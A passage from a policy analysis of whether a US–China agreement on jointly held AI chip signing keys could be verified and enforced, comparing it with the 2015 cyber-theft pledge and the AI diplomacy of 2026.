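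No agreement between the two states protected any of these secrets. Most of the operations began before September 2015, and the pledge did not cover keys stolen for security espionage. Juniper's altered code was still in place when Obama and Xi announced the pledge, but whoever put it there had made no promise about keys. The cases are good evidence that both states will take or weaken such secrets when no agreement forbids it, but not of how either would treat a key it had promised to leave alone.

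## Would a promise about shared AI chip keys fail in the same way?

Neither state has promised not to target the other's keys, so the 2015 pledge is the closest available test. Its value as a predictor depends on how similar the two commitments would be. Suppose the United States and China each held key shares for AI chips, and the chips accepted new firmware and licences only when both states approved them.

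### Five points of comparison

| | 2015 pledge | Shared chip keys |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Stealing business secrets for a commercial purpose | Running the chips without joint approval, whatever the purpose |
| Is a breach visible? | Often not for months or years | Stealing a share may leave no trace; using it leaves a signature |
| Can investigators identify its author? | With difficulty, especially if contractors did it | More easily, since few parties could produce a valid signature |
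| Can technology block it? | No | Partly |
| What does the victim lose? | A company's secrets | Its hold over the other side's chips, perhaps all at once |

A promise about shared keys would define a violation more clearly than the 2015 agreement did. Under that agreement, an accuser had to show why the hackers wanted a file, and many accusations were weakest on that point. A chip checks only whether a signature is valid, so a state that ran chips on a forged licence would have broken the promise whatever its reasons.

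Shared keys have a smaller advantage on visibility than they appear to. The forged login tokens in the Microsoft case could be found only because they had to reach Microsoft's own servers. A state that forged a chip licence would use it on chips in its own data centres, so the other state would have no log to read unless the chips reported to it or its inspectors could enter the sites. The pledge was easier to check in this respect because the victims owned the hacked networks.

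If American investigators did find a licence that Washington had never approved, they would know that somebody had the American share or a way around it. Beijing would be the obvious suspect, though a dishonest employee or a third country might be responsible. Investigators would also have to find out whether a company using forged licences had acted alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations on their territory or computers, so that a failure to report would point to complicity. That would partly close the gap left by the words "knowingly support" in the 2015 agreement.

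The greatest difference is what the victim loses. A stolen engine design harms one company over many years. A state that escaped the controls on AI chips while its rival remained bound by them could pull ahead in a technology that matters to every industry and to the military. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make binding controls unacceptable to many key states.

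### The case that 2015 is a bad omen

In 2015 the US and China made a promise that demanded fairly little of them, yet China very probably broke it within about two years. Shared keys would require both states to accept limits on a technology they consider vital. A pessimist would say that this more demanding promise will fail too.

Both governments would also probably see the theft of a share as ordinary security espionage, which the pledge did not cover. A share held by a US government agency is not business information, and a state would steal it to gain national power rather than to give one manufacturer an advantage.

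The two governments still make promises without any mechanism for carrying them out. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

A state would gain more by cheating on shared keys than on the 2015 agreement, but it could also lose more. The pessimist's first premise, that a promise is harder to keep when it requires a state to give up more, is therefore only partly right. The United States had no commercial theft of its own to resume after a Chinese breach of the 2015 agreement, but under shared keys it could stop signing licences for Chinese chips. Both the gain and the penalty in the cheating formula would rise, and we can't tell from the 2015 case which would rise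 more.

The 2015 pledge also does not show that rivals cannot keep agreements about secret activities, because Obama and Xi set up no way to verify it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on spreading weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on testing. The strongest verification system for each kind had no known major failures, although states had made a few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems did fail, and one repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities. An undetected violation would not appear in this record, and Baker thought states would probably be less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons.

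The premise about espionage is the strongest. A new agreement could explicitly forbid stealing shares, but each government would still expect the other's intelligence agencies to try. The shares' safety would have to depend on how well their holders guarded them, not on the promise.

### The case that it is a poor analogy

The pledge relied on officials to refrain from something they could do at any time, whereas threshold signing removes the ability. If the chips require both shares, China cannot use its share alone to produce a licence that a chip will accept. The parties need not agree on the meaning of "knowingly", and the arrangement does not lapse when a president leaves office. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that a state cannot suddenly abandon rules built into chips if it cannot rewrite them alone.

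This is correct, but it covers only producing a valid signature without the other side's share. Stopping a state from using AI chips without approval also requires four things that the mathematics of threshold signing doesn't guarantee. The other side's share must stay secret, the chips must have no other way to be unlocked, both states must keep signing, and the system must cover every chip that matters.

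The hardware isn't ready either. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules this processor enforces. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain unsolved, and early versions may have to compromise on security. Existing chips have a mixed security record, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the hardware security of leading companies.

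The analogy with 2015 is therefore weak if a state tries to forge a signature using only its own share. It is stronger if the state looks for a way around the lock, because the other side would again have to detect a secret act and decide how to respond.

### Stealing the other side's share

The risk of theft depends heavily on how many shares the chips require. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing any one share it does not already hold, and that thefts are independent. The chance that a given share is stolen within ten years is then 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent.

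| Design | What a cheating state must steal | Calculation | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two: one share per state | The other state's share | 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> | 40% |
| Three of five: two shares per state, one neutral | Any one of the other three shares | 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> | 79% |
| Three of three: one share per state, one neutral | Both of the other shares | (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>)<sup>2</sup> | 16% |
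| Three of three, with new shares every year | Both of the other shares in the same year | 1 − (1 − 0.05<sup>2</sup>)<sup>10</sup> | 2.5% |

Three of five is less safe than two of two here, because each state starts with two shares and needs only one of the other three. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* that every additional share is another target, and that a scheme that tolerates few thefts can be easier to attack than an ordinary key. With the same 5 per cent risk, a single undivided key would have a 40 per cent chance of being stolen over ten years, about half the figure for three of five.

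A third country that held no shares would face a harder task, because it would have to steal at least three of the five. If each share has a 40 per cent chance of being stolen over the decade, the country's chance of success is about 32 per cent. The design is therefore slightly safer than a single key against outsiders, but much less safe against the countries that hold shares.

Replacing the shares each year helps because a share stolen last year cannot be combined with one stolen this year. In the earlier example, where the key *s* is the starting point of the line f(x) = s + ax, the holders would choose a new slope *a* and keep *s* the same. Every other point on the line moves, so the old shares no longer match the new ones. NIST notes that this resets the number of compromised shares to zero.

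But the key itself stays the same. A state that once had enough shares at the same time could have worked out *s* and kept it. Replacing the shares later would not help, and the holders would have to create a new key and make every chip recognise it. Yearly replacement therefore does not reduce the 40 per cent risk under two of two, where a single theft is enough.

The low figures for three of three also depend on the thefts being independent. If all the holders bought the same secure device from one manufacturer, a single flaw could expose both shares a thief needs, and the chance of stealing both would rise from 16 per cent towards 40. The neutral holder might also be an easier target than a great power. If the yearly chance of stealing its share were 20 per cent, the ten-year risk without replacement would be 0.89 × 0.40, or about 36 per cent, nearly as high as under two of two.

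The drawback of requiring every share is that any holder can block a signature by refusing to take part or by losing its share. If each of three holders had a 5 per cent chance of doing so each year, the probability that at least one would block the system within ten years would be 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, again 79 per cent.

If three of the five shares are enough, neither state can block the system alone, because the other state and the neutral holder have three shares between them and can outvote it. Where *k* of *n* shares are needed, a state has a veto only if it holds more than *n − k* of them, which here means more than two. Aarne and Petrie worry that a majority could act against one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly that country uses. They expect major states to insist on a veto, so there are both security and political reasons to require every share.

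### Hiding a second way into the chip

A state with a back door into the chips would not need the other state's share of the key. Before the states could share control, the chip's designer would have to give up its power to sign firmware and prove to the other side that it had done so in every chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an untrusted designer is a bigger problem than an untrusted factory. Inspectors must confirm that the chip matches its published design and that the design contains nothing hidden.

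Inspectors can compare a chip with its design by removing its layers one by one and scanning each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample. Aarne and Petrie give the example of testing one chip in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance of the sample including at least one would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>). The chance would be over 99 per cent for 5,000 altered chips, but less than 10 per cent for 100.

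Sampling would probably expose a plan to build a large cluster of altered chips, but it would do little to stop a state from extracting a powerful AI model from the system, since one compromised device might be enough. A firmware flaw would be worse still, because anyone who found it could unlock every chip of the same type without altering the hardware.

If the two sides could not agree to trust one design, each could supply its own security processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A Chinese back door would then work only if the American processor had the same flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security hardware from roughly 5 per cent of the chip's cost to roughly 10 per cent.

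The two processors would still need a casing that both sides trust to protect the part that compares them. One option might be to put one side's enclosure inside the other's. A mismatch locks the device, so either side could disable chips by deliberately making its own processor fail. That risk would be unlikely to reassure the Chinese government, which summoned Nvidia over a suspected off-switch in the H20.

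### Refusing to sign an update

A state's refusal to sign firmware updates would have no counterpart in the 2015 agreement. Firmware needs regular updates to fix flaws and, under a binding agreement, to change the rules. To ensure that everyone installs them, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each version expire after, say, three months, and that the chip then lock down. A state could therefore threaten to stop chips everywhere by withholding its signature until it got what it wanted. Its threat would be even stronger if it had secretly escaped the controls on its own chips, because only the other side's chips would stop.

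Unlike theft, a refusal is made openly by a known state, but its motive is again hard to judge. A state might refuse an update because it feared a back door, or because the update would fix a flaw that its own hackers were using. The other government would see the same refusal in both cases.

A holder could also deliberately supply a faulty partial signature and blame a technical fault. NIST describes methods for detecting when a holder misuses its share, so this trick might fail.

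Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the holders, such as a majority, extend the life of the current firmware when they cannot agree on a new version. This does not help much if the United States and China are the only holders, since a majority of two is both of them. Allowing either state to extend it alone would end the hostage-taking, but a state could then cheat by publicly approving stricter firmware and secretly extending the old version for some of its own data centres.

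Chips could report which version they run, but a government might claim any missing chips had been lost in transit. The devices that hold the shares could also number everything they sign, so a second, secret approval would leave a gap or a conflict in the sequence. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of such a system to further research.

Another remedy is a limited fallback mode. After the firmware expired, chips would still run in small clusters or run AI models the parties had already approved, so a refusal would halt new frontier research but not everyday services. Aarne and Petrie think this mode would be very hard to build into early versions, and that even with it, major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

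### Leaving the regime

A state could also leave the agreement. Its chips would then stop working as their licences ran out, but it might have saved up licences beforehand. In Petrie's 2024 example, 63 saved licences would keep a chip running for about a year. Petrie suggests issuing new licences only to chips that can prove they have used up their old ones.

The slower way to leave the system is to build chips that it doesn't cover. Aarne and Petrie expect this to take long enough for other states to react, since no country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips when they wrote in 2025. But controls on American chips might speed it up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room foreign competitors have to offer trusted alternatives.

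A state could appear to take part while running hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposed AI agreements. Four included off-switches and three included firmware-based licences, but the proposals focused less on finding chips outside the controls. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, had located data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips had no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

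This weakness affects both sides. Under the agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each have to verify that the other had declared all its relevant computing equipment. Otherwise, according to the paper, suspicion of secret development could cause the agreement to collapse. Even a perfect lock on declared chips would not remove that suspicion.

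Aarne and Petrie also offer a simple model of when a state would want to break out. They set the value of staying in the agreement at 1. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and *p* the chance that the state that breaks out first would win if there were no catastrophe. Breaking out pays when

W × (1 − d) × p > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, *p* must exceed 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much a government values dominance, which nobody can measure from outside. In the model, losing the race is as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments would probably prefer defeat to extinction, which would make breaking out more tempting in some cases.

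### The design that depends least on trust

The chance *p* depends partly on how quickly the other side can respond, and a strong lock can slow that response. If China secretly bypassed a joint lock, American chips would remain locked until the United States found its own way to bypass it. If the chips only reported what they were doing, the United States could stop complying as soon as it detected the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one that physically restricts the chips.

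But such an agreement could collapse very quickly, because both states would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready to use. A lock would be the better choice if breaking the rules for a few hours could give one state a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie did not find that particularly plausible in April 2025, but faster AI progress would make it more plausible.

If the two states insisted on a joint power to stop chips, the best design considered here would require all three shares, replace them every year, and use a security processor from each side with a limited fallback mode. No single theft or back door would defeat it. But the states would have to trust that nobody kept a copy of the key when it was created, that the neutral holder would resist bribes and threats, and that no holder would refuse to sign for selfish reasons.

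*Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a less demanding arrangement. Each state would approve licences for its own chips, but only on a small number of known devices. The other state would monitor all communication with those devices, so it could see every approval but not block any. Neither state could shut down the other's chips, and a state would no longer gain permission by stealing a key, since it could already license its own chips openly.

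The states could also avoid relying on processors inside the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet work.

Of these options, monitored licensing depends least on trust, because each state relies mainly on what it can observe and keeps control of its own chips. But it would not prevent violations, which is what seemed to set shared keys apart from the 2015 pledge. Each state would still have to trust that the monitoring equipment reports accurately and that no unmonitored device can approve licences. It would also have to trust that the other side had declared all its chips, because monitoring the declared ones would not reveal a hidden data centre.

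## What terms would make a chip-key agreement easier to judge and enforce?

Joint locks and monitored licensing would both need a written agreement. Much of the difficulty in judging the 2015 agreement came from particular words and omissions, which the drafters of a new one could avoid. But no wording can make a state want to comply, and each improvement would still leave some way to cheat.

### Breaches that inspectors can observe

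The 2015 pledge raised questions of motive. A chip-key agreement could avoid them by listing events that count as breaches whatever the reason, such as a chip running firmware that the two states had not jointly approved, or a declared chip leaving its site without notice.

The list of violations should also include refusing an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an agreement can define non-cooperation as a violation, or let the other side presume that the uncooperative state is hiding one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The 2015 agreement instead let either government decline to help by citing its own laws.

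The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how specific such rules can be. It would ban AI training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also prohibit keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, a limit inspectors can check by counting chips, without having to determine what anyone intends to do with them.

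The limits on cluster size and total computation have to be consistent, though. If each of 16 H100s performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the group reaches 10<sup>22</sup> in about two weeks. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore carry out a run that legally requires monitoring, although it would need about four years to reach the banned level.

Rules of this kind can also fail to achieve their purpose, because a state might stay within every limit while using better algorithms to build more dangerous systems with the same chips. Without a test of intent, a technician who installed the wrong firmware by mistake would put his country in breach. The agreement would need a lesser category of breach for mistakes that a state reports and corrects promptly.

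### A log of every signature

The 2015 agreement did not require either government to open its records. Under a chip-key agreement, each state could hold a copy of a log of every firmware version and licence they have both approved. Each entry would include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If anyone altered an old entry, all the later fingerprints would change and the two copies would no longer match.

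Inspectors could then compare the log with each chip's internal counter. If the log shows 63 licences for a chip (about a year's supply in Petrie's 2024 example) but the counter shows 70, either the counter is faulty or somebody signed seven licences in secret.

If someone stole a key and used it to sign elsewhere, the log would not contain that signature. Inspectors would find the forgery only if they read the chip that used it, and they cannot read chips in a data centre they do not know about. An accurate log also reveals how much computing each state is doing, which would interest the other side's military planners.

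### Creating the keys together

A joint key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which engineers from both sides create a key in front of witnesses, using equipment that both have examined. The complete key need not exist even then. Suppose the United States secretly chooses a random line f(x) = *u* + *a*x and China chooses g(x) = *v* + *b*x. The United States sends China the value f(2), and China sends back g(1). Each then adds two values to get its share:

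US share = f(1) + g(1)

Chinese share = f(2) + g(2)

Both shares lie on the line f(x) + g(x), which starts at *u* + *v*, the signing key. Neither side knows this key, because the United States never learns *v* and China never learns *u*. Each side also publishes a value derived from its secret number, and anyone can combine the two published values into the public key that the chips will use. Both sides have to seal their values before either reveals one, since a side that saw the other's value first could choose its own to control the public key.

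This method largely removes the worry that somebody kept a copy of the whole key when it was created. It works only if both secret numbers are unpredictable. Juniper's firewalls had a weakened random number generator, which is a good reason for each state to generate its own number on its own hardware. Even if the key ceremony is flawless, the chips might still accept another key, so inspectors would also have to examine the chips.

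### A ban on seeking the other side's share

A new agreement could say that neither state will seek, obtain, keep or use the other's key share, or tamper with the devices that protect it, by any means or for any purpose. "For any purpose" would cover security espionage and "by any means" would cover bribing an engineer, neither of which the 2015 pledge covered. The clause should also omit the word "knowingly", so that a state answers for its contractors even if no official knew what they were doing. This rule is strict, but a state chooses its contractors and can keep them away from the other side's keys.

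The ban on hacking would have to be narrow, because outlawing all hacking of data centres would remove one of the few ways to find a hidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists national intelligence work, including hacking and intercepted communications, among the ways to check compliance.

If the agreement banned stealing keys, a proven theft would be a breach rather than ordinary spying, and the victim could claim a response agreed in advance. The ban would not make thieves easier to catch.

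### Evidence and penalties agreed beforehand

The United States and China never agreed on what would prove a violation of the 2015 pledge. A chip-key agreement could specify which records count as evidence, how long the accused state has to explain a discrepancy, and how many discrepancies are enough to establish a violation.

The number of bad readings required for a finding matters more than it may seem to. Suppose inspectors read 100,000 chips a year, spread evenly over 100 sites, and one chip in 10,000 gives a wrong reading because of a fault. They would raise about ten false alarms a year. If the agreement instead required three bad readings at the same site in a year, and faults were independent, a false finding would occur about once in 65 years. Faults aren't fully independent, since one bad update can affect a whole site, so false findings would probably be more frequent than that.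 The higher threshold would also let a state run forbidden firmware on two chips at every site, or 200 in all, without triggering a finding.

Someone also has to decide disputed cases. A panel with equal numbers from each side would probably deadlock on the serious ones, and a neutral chair would face great pressure from both governments. Agreed standards also wouldn't help a state that learned of cheating from a spy and couldn't prove its case without exposing him.

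Penalties could rise with the seriousness of the finding. An unexplained discrepancy might lead to an extra inspection, while a confirmed breach might let the injured state stop licensing a set number of the other's chips. If a state stole a key share, the victim could be free of the limits until the two states created new keys. These penalties would address Iklé's point that detection deters little unless the violator expects a response.

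*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through verification technology, to prevent abuse. With only two parties, that rule would let the accused state veto its own punishment. Under a joint lock, however, the injured state can withhold its signature without anyone's permission. Written penalties would mainly limit the scale and length of that state's response. They could not force it to respond, and a president who wanted a trade deal might still ignore a breach.

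### Why inspection is hard to accept

States seldom get as far as negotiating details like these. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Each side needs to be confident that the other is complying, but inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets and leave the inspected state less secure. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can catch cheating without doing too much harm to the inspected state's security. Otherwise, two states may go on arming even though both would prefer to stop.

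The cheating formula shows that heavier penalties can replace some inspection. If cheating is worth 50 to a state and the penalty is 200, inspectors need more than a 25 per cent chance of catching and blaming the state to deter cheating. A state will refuse inspections that thorough if they would expose secrets worth more to it than the agreement. With a penalty of 500, a chance just above 10 per cent is enough, and less intrusive inspections might achieve that. However, heavier penalties also make a false accusation more dangerous.

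Coe and Vaynman's problem is severe for AI chips. To look for hidden circuits, inspectors would compare a scanned chip with its design files. China already has many American chips it could scan, but the design files would help it far more in copying them. An inspector might also find a flaw and keep it secret so that their government could exploit it in other chips of the same type.

A visitor to a data centre can learn how many chips a state has and where to aim a missile. With deeper access, the visitor might also learn what the state's military is computing or steal a trained AI model.

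The devices that hold the key shares are much less sensitive. They are small and single-purpose, and they contain no AI models or military data. The states could publish the designs and let each other's engineers take samples apart. Inspecting these devices closely and data centres lightly would expose fewer secrets, but light inspection of data centres would make it easier to hide chips.

### What inspectors could use now

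*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025, draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Scher and Thiergart add physical inspections and a limit on how fast chips can exchange data.

| Method | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Record what the chip runs, for confidential analysis | Basic versions are common, but not yet secure enough |
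| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs further development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs further development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start with little preparation |
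| National intelligence | Look for hidden sites and false declarations | Established, but hard for others to check |
| Physical inspection | Count chips and install cameras | Could start at once if states allow access |
| Data-rate limits | Stop groups of chips from joining a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |

The methods that depend on people are the most ready, but they work better when more people know about a violation. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a secret data centre than a stolen key share. If each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the violation in a given year, a hidden data centre with 50 staff who know its purpose has a 64 per cent chance of exposure each year (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). If only five intelligence officers know about a stolen key share, the chance is about 10 per cent.

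Data-rate limits look especially useful for the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to anything else. The slow connection could carry the text of an AI model's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips and cables but would not have to see any code.

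Checking exactly what a chip has computed is harder. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need a computing centre that both states trusted not to leak the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says these centres still need to be built, and warns that states could probably evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

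The paper proposing the draft treaty is more optimistic and says the terms would be technically sufficient if states adopted them now. The two assessments differ mostly over access. Under the treaty, inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips, then visit less often as tamper-resistant devices became available. This access would make up for the missing technology, but it is the kind of intrusion that states are least willing to accept. The paper concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

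### The commitments of 2026

US–China diplomacy on AI is at a much earlier stage. In Manhattan on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). A chip-key agreement would therefore concern a subject close to one they had chosen not to discuss.

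Trump and Xi accepted the idea of an alert system during Xi's state visit later that week. The official Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), has three sentences on the AI dialogue and the incident channel, and sets the next exchange of views for November. The American wording, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), is almost identical but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

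Neither passage includes verification terms. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements still did not specify by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

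In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models as part of the planned dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would help each country test its own models, but it would not let either check the other's.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for US–China relations in general, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

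This promise, as Bessent described it, would be even harder to judge than the 2015 pledge. A stolen file can turn up in a competitor's product, but an outsider who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer considered the decision or just approved what a computer recommended.

| | 2015 agreement | 2026 AI commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Commercial cyber theft | None in the September AI passages; military decisions without human involvement, according to Bessent |
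| Dialogue | Led by ministers, twice a year | Next exchange set for November 2026 |
| Task of the dialogue | Review responses to requests for help | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Direct line | Hotline for problems with those requests | Channel for undefined "incidents" |
| Verification | None | None in the published AI passages |

The 2015 dialogue had something to review, but the September commitments require so little that they would be hard to break, though the details may come later. The 2015 hotline took about 11 months to start working, and at that pace the AI channel would open in August 2027.

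### Talk, but sign nothing?

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, thinks the two governments should go no further than talks. It published *AI Dialogue with China* in May 2026, the week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels and voluntary norms but warns that friendly talks can gradually lead to binding limits, which hold back the side that complies.

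R Street gives two examples of treaties that failed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other four had spent years planning their navies around limits that Japan no longer observed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed less visibly, because the Soviet Union stayed in it while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects AI to allow both kinds of failure, arguing that AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage and that a research programme that breaks the rules looks just like one that follows them.

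The Soviet example shows the danger of signing an agreement without verification, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections. The 2015 pledge had the same weakness. Japan left the naval treaty openly, so the remaining members knew that the limits no longer bound it. A chip-key agreement could prepare for such an exit by requiring notice and immediately releasing the other side from its limits.

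R Street's point about tonnage is correct for AI research in general. Algorithms have no physical quantity to measure, and the draft treaty has to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to police research. But chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, and an agreement on keys would count chips and signatures, not measure an AI system's capability. Finding chips that a state has not declared is harder than counting the declared ones.

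The two states could also begin with steps that would do the United States little harm if China cheated. They could use the new incident channel to report lost key shares and unexplained signatures. Engineers from both countries could then hold a trial key ceremony and run a shared log for 1,000 chips in a third country, while each side tried to break the other's devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends pilot programmes and deliberate attacks like these. By Epoch AI's count, 1,000 chips would be about one in 20,000 of the world's frontier AI chips. If the trial worked, the two states could move to monitored licensing, with each still controlling its own chips.

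R Street could fairly reply that this is the drift it warned about. An expiry date on each stage would help, since the arrangement would end unless both governments renewed it. But good behaviour in a trial is weak evidence of what a state will do later, because a government that planned to escape a joint lock would have strong reason to comply while only 1,000 chips were at stake.

R Street is right that neither government should sign a binding agreement on a joint lock now, because the devices needed to verify it are unfinished. Its advice is less convincing as a permanent rule. Verification could also benefit American companies, since Washington might allow more exports if it could check how buyers used the chips.
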